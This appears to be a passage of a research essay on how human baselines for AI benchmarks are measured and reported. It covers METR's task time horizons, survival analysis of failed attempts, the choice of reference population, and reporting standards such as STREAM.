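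A speed difference that was the same for every task would have a limited effect on forecasts. If maintainers were always ten times faster than contractors, using the maintainers' times would make every AI model's time horizon a tenth as long, but the horizons would double just as quickly. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving all horizons would delay the projected arrival of AI with a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the horizons' doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

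However, the ratio can change with the length of the task. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software, includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. METR had its own baseliners, who lacked that preparation, attempt six of the tasks. Four were estimated to take less than 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times was 32.9 minutes, while Kwa and colleagues had used 3.9 minutes to represent the category. On the two tasks estimated to take one to four hours, the baseliners averaged 132 minutes, close to the 120 used for that category.

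A likely explanation is that newcomers need time to learn the code, however small the repair is. As a result, baseliners took only four times as long on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones, while the estimates put the ratio at about 31. AI models' time horizons on SWE-bench Verified appeared to double about every 70 days, faster than on METR's own tasks, and Kwa and colleagues think the low estimates for easy repairs may be part of the reason.

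### Which measure is steadier

Rein is right about groups that differ mainly in whether people can do the task at all. A success-conditioned time lies between the typical times of the groups it combines. If successful newcomers take three times as long as successful experts, changing the mix of the two groups can't change the time by more than a factor of three, even if experts succeed eight times as often. Familiarity with a tool will often create this kind of difference, because someone who doesn't know the tool may never finish.

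Filan is right about groups that differ mainly in speed, because their success rates vary less than their completion times if people have enough time and reason to finish. Differences in context often mainly affect speed, since a competent outsider can usually learn an unfamiliar codebase eventually.

Many real tasks combine the two cases. On Issue 8, the contractor took more than five times as long as the maintainer, and the contractor's solution still needed changes. For METR's longer tasks, which its baseliners often failed, completion time is probably the steadier measure as long as METR consistently recruits people with little context. It would be much less steady if METR used maintainers for some tasks and outsiders for others.

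### The costs of leaving out failures

Completion time is steadier because it excludes the people who found the task hardest, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst for long tasks, where failures were most common. They may therefore be underestimating both AI models' abilities and how fast those abilities are improving.

Leaving out failures also means that the times for different tasks come from different people. Suppose half of a group are strong programmers who work twice as fast as the others. On an easy task, the strong programmers take 30 minutes and the others take 60, for a geometric mean of 42 minutes. A second task involves twice as much work, and only the strong programmers complete it, in 60 minutes. The second task would take each person twice as long, but its recorded time is only 1.4 times as long.

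Assigning tasks by hand could have a similar effect. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which could change the estimated doubling time. Testing this would require data that METR has not published, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it. The doubling time barely changed in the other checks. However, if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons themselves would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

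Rein suggested that survival analysis could use the failures. Medical researchers use this method when some patients leave a study before it ends. If a person gives up after three hours, we know only that they needed more than three hours to complete the task.

Suppose four people attempt a task. One finishes after two hours, one quits after three, one finishes after four, and one quits after eight. METR's method uses only the two successes and gives 2.8 hours. Survival analysis starts with all four people. After two hours, one has finished, so 75% are unfinished. The person who quits at three hours leaves the calculation. Two people are still working at four hours, and one of them finishes, which halves the unfinished share to 37.5%. The estimated median is therefore four hours, when the unfinished share first drops below half.

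This calculation assumes that people who quit would have had the same prospects as those who kept working if they had continued. That is plausible for someone whose machine crashed, but not for someone who quit because they were stuck. Rein also thinks METR would need more attempts per task to use failures effectively. METR acknowledges that survival analysis would lengthen its measured times, and its March 2026 note lists accounting for failures among the reasonable changes it had not yet made.

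Including failures also brings back much of the dependence on who attempts the task. In the tool example, suppose everyone who fails is still working when an eight-hour limit expires. If 80% of the group know the tool, 64% of the group finish in an hour, so the median time is one hour. If only 20% know it, 24% of the group ever finish, so the median is more than eight hours. The same change in the group raised the success-conditioned time only from 62 to 87 minutes. Researchers therefore have to choose between leaving out the people who fail and using a measure that depends heavily on how many of them they recruit.

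Mixed groups can also distort survival analyses of how people or AI models fail. Some analysts have modeled the fall in success on longer tasks as the result of a risk of failure in each minute of work. Their fitted curves suggest that this per-minute risk declines as a task goes on, especially for people. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that differences between tasks could produce the same curve.

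Differences between people could also make the average failure rate fall over time. Suppose people who know a tool fail at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and people who don't fail at a rate of 1 per hour. If the two groups start out the same size, the average rate starts at 0.55 per hour. After three hours, most of the people who don't know the tool have failed, and the average rate among everyone still working is 0.16, although nobody has become less likely to fail.

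### Multiplication and differential equations

Filan raised another problem with timing only successful people. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and many people can do it. Solving a simple differential equation may also take a couple of minutes, but only for people who have learned how. METR's method would rate the two tasks as equally difficult, although the equation seems harder in some sense. A success rate among adults in general would show the difference.

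Rein answered that METR wants to factor out expertise, which other benchmarks already cover, and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires. Rein conceded that this idea is hard to define precisely and that the question is still open.

His answer is reasonable for METR's purpose, since AI models have usually been trained on text about differential equations and may still go wrong in a long series of steps. But it still requires choosing a group of people. Factoring out expertise means timing people who already have it, and someone must decide how much they should have. The equation is a two-minute task for a mathematician, but it would be a three-hour task for a student who needed that long to look up and learn the method.

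Human completion time also leaves out some of what makes tasks hard for AI models. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation was new or a mistake could be permanent. Among tasks of similar length, AI models' success rate was about eight percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. A forum post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyses METR's results with a statistical model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which METR's model does not.

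### Long tasks that nobody has timed

Completion time can't be measured from successful attempts when nobody attempts a task or nobody succeeds. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of its test released in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks were supposed to take people at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

An estimate of completion time depends on whom the estimator has in mind, much as an Angoff judge's estimate depends on the imagined candidate. Estimates are also less precise than measured times. In a March 2026 analysis of tasks that had both, METR concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take anywhere from four hours to 64.

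The longest estimates of task length are probably too high on average, because some are among the longest only through error. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect and makes times too short. METR's rough correction for errors in task length reduced the leading AI models' time horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Such errors could also distort the trend. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The strongest models' horizons depend most on these tasks, and most of the times for these tasks do not come from successes, so the claim that a success is solid information has limited relevance for those models.

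### Minimum viewing time

Another approach sets the time in advance and counts how many people succeed. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, did this for recognising objects in photographs. They showed people an image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, then asked them to choose the object from a list of 50. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest of these durations at which at least half of people choose correctly. If two of seven people recognise the teapot in an image after 50 milliseconds and five of seven do after 100, the image's minimum viewing time is 100 milliseconds.

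The main experiment collected 200,382 answers from 2,647 online workers on 4,771 images. Seven people saw each image at each of the six durations. This measure counts failures, and participants cannot shorten the recorded time by giving up early, because the researchers control how long the image appears.

Mayo and colleagues also avoided most differences in familiarity by using household objects that almost everyone would know, but other conditions still affected the results. When 12 people repeated the experiment with 200 of the images in a laboratory, they were nearly 100% accurate after 10 seconds, about 10 percentage points better than the online workers. Mayo and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to distraction at home. At 17 milliseconds, the laboratory group was about half as accurate as the online workers, which they attribute to slow home monitors that showed the images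 for longer than intended.

Seven people per duration is also a small sample for judging whether half of people can recognise an image. If only 40% can, at least four of the seven will still succeed 29% of the time.

Researchers could adapt the measure to software by finding the shortest time limit within which half of a group completes a task. Testing six limits with seven people each would require 42 attempts per task, or about $11,000 at METR's average cost per attempt. Giving one group a single long limit would be cheaper, since a person who finishes in 50 minutes would also have met a one-hour limit. However, people may work faster when they know time is short.

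The result would depend on the group, as the median from survival analysis does. In the tool example, the shortest sufficient limit would be one hour if 80% of the group know the tool, but no limit would be long enough if only 20% do. Minimum viewing time works well for photographs of teapots largely because almost everybody can recognise one.

### Estimating human time from AI results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, avoid recruiting new people altogether. They estimate each task's difficulty from which AI models succeed at it, using an item response model like Birnbaum's. They then convert difficulty into human time using METR's original 170 tasks. If b is a task's difficulty and h is its human time, the conversion is a straight line:

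log h = slope × b + intercept.

The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's human times, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. If one task takes people an hour and another is two units harder, the method predicts that the second will take them about five hours. It can make this prediction without any person attempting the second task, as long as enough AI models have attempted it.

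Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on Cybench, whose tasks have first-solve times from hacking competitions. For 92.3% of the tasks they analysed, the prediction was between half and twice the recorded time. They left out tasks that no AI model had solved, because the method cannot estimate their difficulty reliably. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose with the annotators' time categories and matched them better than the alternatives did.

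One alternative replaced item response theory with the share of AI models that succeeded at each task, and it substantially underestimated completion times on both benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute the underestimation on Cybench to differences in the models' ability, which a simple success rate ignores.

The good results are hard to interpret because the human times are for different groups. METR timed professionals with little context, first-solve times come from the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams, and the SWE-bench estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code. A prediction within a factor of two of the fastest team's time could be far too short for a typical team.

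The method also assumes that the relationship between AI difficulty and human time stays the same on new tasks. It will underestimate the time for a task that is easy for AI models but slow for people, such as one that requires remembering many facts. The conversion to hours still depends on the people METR timed. If METR had timed maintainers who were ten times faster on every task, the same AI results would produce predictions a tenth as long.

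## Choosing and reporting a reference population

Success rates and completion times both need a stated group of people. Researchers have proposed three main candidates, and each suits a different question. The last column of the table applies them to the oxDNA task using invented figures: 90% of regular oxDNA users can fix the files, about one person in 90,000 worldwide can, and educated adults succeed twice as often as people in general.

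| Reference population | Question that the success rate answers | Success rate on the oxDNA task |
|---|---|---|
| People who would ordinarily do the task | How often does someone in this line of work succeed? | 90% |
| Adults with at least an upper secondary education | How unusual is the ability among educated adults? | 1 in 45,000 |
| Everyone in the world | How rare is the ability among all people? | 1 in 90,000 |

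### The case for each population

The argument for testing people who would ordinarily do the task is practical. In the AXRP interview, Rein said that METR wants its results to connect very directly to real work, which is why it doesn't test passers-by. If an AI system fixes the oxDNA files 95% of the time and biophysicists who use the software fix them 90% of the time, a laboratory that employs biophysicists can use the comparison directly.

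Success rates among the people who ordinarily do a task are much less useful for ranking tasks. People mostly take on work they can do, so nearly every task would have a high rate. Each task also has its own population. If 90% of biophysicists can fix the oxDNA files and 90% of web developers can fix a broken web page, the two tasks may still differ in difficulty.

It can also be unclear who ordinarily does a task. METR's times are meant to apply to a new hire or contractor with little context, but the maintainers of METR's own code ordinarily repair it, and they worked much faster than contractors. Hardly anyone solves coloured-grid puzzles like those in ARC as part of their job.

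*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, proposes testing educated adults. The researchers wanted a broad sample to capture the range of human ability. They also wanted to know how AI systems would cope with real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain through schooling and develop fully only as adults. Because the same kind of people attempt every task, results for different abilities are comparable. An AI system's score is the percentage of the sample it outperforms, so a system at the 80th percentile for memory and the 20th for attention is clearly weak at attention.

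Such a sample reveals little about specialist work. If one educated adult in 45,000 can fix the oxDNA files, a sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of including nobody who can. Even for general abilities, the top of the scale depends on very few people, since only ten in 1,000 are above the 99th percentile. The researchers accept that a practical sample is unlikely to cover the full range of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions about a system that reached the 99th percentile on everything. They do not name a country, and a representative sample of Japanese adults might give different results from one of Brazilian adults.

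Romero and colleagues defend using the world population as the reference by comparing it to the metre. The metre was first defined as an agreed fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and they argue that a unit of ability could likewise be based on an agreed human reference. The world population has the advantage that nobody can choose its members to make an AI model look better. Graduate students and online workers, by contrast, are often used as the human reference because they are easy to recruit.

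The analogy is weaker for the measurement itself. Surveyors could measure part of the distance from pole to equator and calculate the rest by geometry, but no comparable rule connects the success rate of the people tested with that of everyone else. Romero and colleagues used language models to extrapolate, and the estimates were worst for countries culturally distant from the models' training data. They warn that the scale could treat one culture's educational norms as the standard of difficulty for everyone. Even with a perfect estimate for the world population, the laboratory would not know whether an AI system was as reliable as its biophysicists.

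For specialist software tasks, only the first population gives success rates that a study of realistic size could measure. Testing a second group as well, such as good programmers who have never used oxDNA, would be more informative. The difference between the groups would show how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the software and its field.

### How often studies describe the people they tested

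Most reports do not contain enough information to identify any reference population. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced the visual question answering benchmarks in one software toolkit as of January 2026. A language model located the relevant passages, and one of the researchers verified every entry.

Kang and colleagues found that 52 reports had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, which leaves at most 21 that gave both. Only one report included a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Of the 47 reports with a numerical human score, 40 put it above 70%, but readers often cannot tell how many people produced such a score or who they were. Kang and colleagues point out that the studies themselves may have been careful, since the audit covers only what was reported.

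Similar omissions are common in studies where people judge the quality of computer-written text. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) applied 20 reporting criteria to papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that many left out important details. The researchers gave credit for any information on a criterion, however incomplete, so the true gaps are probably larger. Readers need to know much the same things about these judges as about baseliners.

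### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) includes requirements for reporting human baselines, which the table summarises. It is a standard for how AI developers' published model reports describe benchmarks of chemical or biological abilities that someone could misuse. It grades how well a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

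| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number of participants and their qualifications, including experts' fields | Method of recruitment and any likely bias in the sample |
| Results | Summary statistics, such as the average score | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time spent on a typical question, and problems such as poor motivation |

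A report must include these details even if another organisation tested the participants. McCaslin and colleagues care about incentives partly because unmotivated participants would lower the human score and make an AI model look more dangerous than it is. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison, such as the score of a more capable AI model.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared this standard with three reports that predate it. These reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of spring 2025. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, and eight of these in full. Individual evaluations were described much less completely. The best-described evaluations in the Gemini report met only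 5 of 19 applicable criteria in part or in full, compared with 11 of 23 in the Claude report.

The Gemini report compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts took the Virology Capabilities Test in a harder format. They had to identify every true statement in a list, while Gemini had to choose a single answer.

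The same change of format affected comparisons between AI models. OpenAI's o3 and o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one answer, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when they had to find all the true statements. A developer who lacks a human baseline therefore can't always copy one from the benchmark's original paper.

Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time, but they examined only three reports, and some of their judgements were subjective.

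### What a report must state

STREAM covers much of what another laboratory would need to reproduce a success rate, but its baseline criteria do not specifically mention tool familiarity, context or abandoned attempts. The table gives a fuller list that includes these items, filled in for an invented study of the CUDA kernel task.

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Professional programmers with at least three years of paid Python work, according to their CVs |
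| Recruitment | Advertisements on two freelancing sites in March 2026; 90 eligible applicants, from whom the researchers drew 20 with CUDA experience and 20 without, at random |
| Assignment | Everyone attempts the same task and learns what it is only after agreeing to take part |
| Tool familiarity | "With CUDA" means at least three working kernels written before; "without" means none |
| Context | Nobody has seen the program before; everyone gets the same two-page guide to it |
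| Aids | Web search and documentation, but no AI tools; reviewers check screen recordings |
| Time | One attempt of up to eight hours, including reading the instructions |
| Pay | $80 an hour, plus $200 for success; no other paid task to move on to |
| Abandoned attempts | Count as failures; 8 people quit (1 with CUDA, 7 without), 11 ran out of time and 3 submitted solutions that failed |
| Results by subgroup | With CUDA, 16 of 20 succeeded (80%, 95% interval 56–94%); without, 2 of 20 (10%, interval 1–32%) |

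The overall success rate is 45% only because the researchers recruited equal numbers from each group. Readers can use the subgroup results to calculate the rate for a different population. For example, it would be 31% for an employer where 30% of programmers have CUDA experience.

The entry on abandoned attempts shows how much each group's success rate depends on counting them as failures. If all seven people without CUDA experience who quit had continued and succeeded, that group's rate would have been 45% instead of 10%. The rate for the group with CUDA experience could have risen only from 80% to 85%.

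Some recent studies already report many of these details. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, required its human baseliners to have a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of experience in molecular biology or cloning (copying pieces of DNA), and two years of Python. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. These requirements are better evidence of familiarity with the tools than a degree alone, but two years of Python does not guarantee that someone has used the software package a task needs.

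*SciPredict* reports its baseliners' degrees, fields and countries. About 74% had doctorates and 49% specialised in biology, which is consistent with a group of 39 people. Because the researchers matched people to questions in their own subfields, the success rate on any one question applies to a much smaller group than "scientists with doctorates".

Kang and colleagues also report that 33 of the 153 people who started their online experiment did not finish within the 140-minute limit and had their submissions rejected. The people whose answers counted scored 81% under guided search. If the other 33 would have scored 70%, including them would have lowered the human score by about two and a half percentage points.

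### Why a written standard would not keep the measure fixed

Two laboratories that follow the same specification could still struggle to test the same population, because experts are expensive and sometimes rare. Kwa and colleagues recorded 2,529 hours of human attempts, almost all of it on 558 attempts at the longer tasks, which averaged about four and a half hours each. At that length and $80 an hour, 40 attempts at the CUDA task would cost $14,400 before bonuses. If only 200 people in the world met the criteria for another task and one in five agreed to take part, a single study of 40 would use everyone available. A second laboratory would have to either relax the criteria or retest people who had already seen the task.

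The population also changes over time. Suppose the share of programmers who know CUDA rises from 10% to 30%. The success rate among all programmers would rise from 17% to 31%, even though the task is the same and only the people who learned CUDA have a different chance of success. Tools change too, and a new version of oxDNA that clearly identified the faulty setting would make the task easier for everyone.

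Researchers should report when they measured a success rate, because people's skills change. They could track these changes by giving later baseliners some of the original tasks, as examiners reuse questions to link two tests. This works well if people have become better at programming in general, but less well if they have learned one tool, because only the tasks that need that tool become easier.

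AI tools are changing the population faster than most earlier tools did. In August 2025, METR began a study in which it paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided, for each task they submitted, whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and another completed none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI.

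METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The study measured working time instead of success. A benchmark that assigns fixed tasks would prevent people from holding tasks back, but they could still refuse to take part or quit. A success rate for unaided programmers would then describe those willing to work without AI, who may differ from other programmers in skill as well as habits.

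Studies set very different rules about AI help. Kelly and colleagues allowed only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and banned even copying and pasting. *ABC-Bench* also banned AI, and enforced the ban by checking screenshots and comparing people's answers with those of AI models. In *TasteVal*, the experts worked with an AI coder, Opus 4.8, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let 420 online workers use AI tools to look for information but not rely on them exclusively, which left each person to decide how much help to take.

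The rules on AI use differed even between two sets of tasks that METR combined into one measure. Kwa and colleagues excluded HCAST attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools, but people who attempted the RE-Bench tasks could use AI. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench. Because the average human score sets the pass mark for those tasks, any such increase would also have made them harder for AI models to pass.

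*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people the same tools as the AI systems they are compared with. This is a good rule for calculators and web search, but some AI systems can also use other AI systems. If people could use them too, and an AI completed a task 90% of the time, anyone who submitted its work would succeed 90% of the time. The success rate would hardly depend on who attempted the task, but it would measure the AI's ability instead of people's, and it could change whenever a developer released a new model.

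Attempts made without AI are still the better basis for a scale of human difficulty, even if fewer people work that way. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay, which might persuade more developers to work without AI, but neither would restore skills people have lost through disuse.
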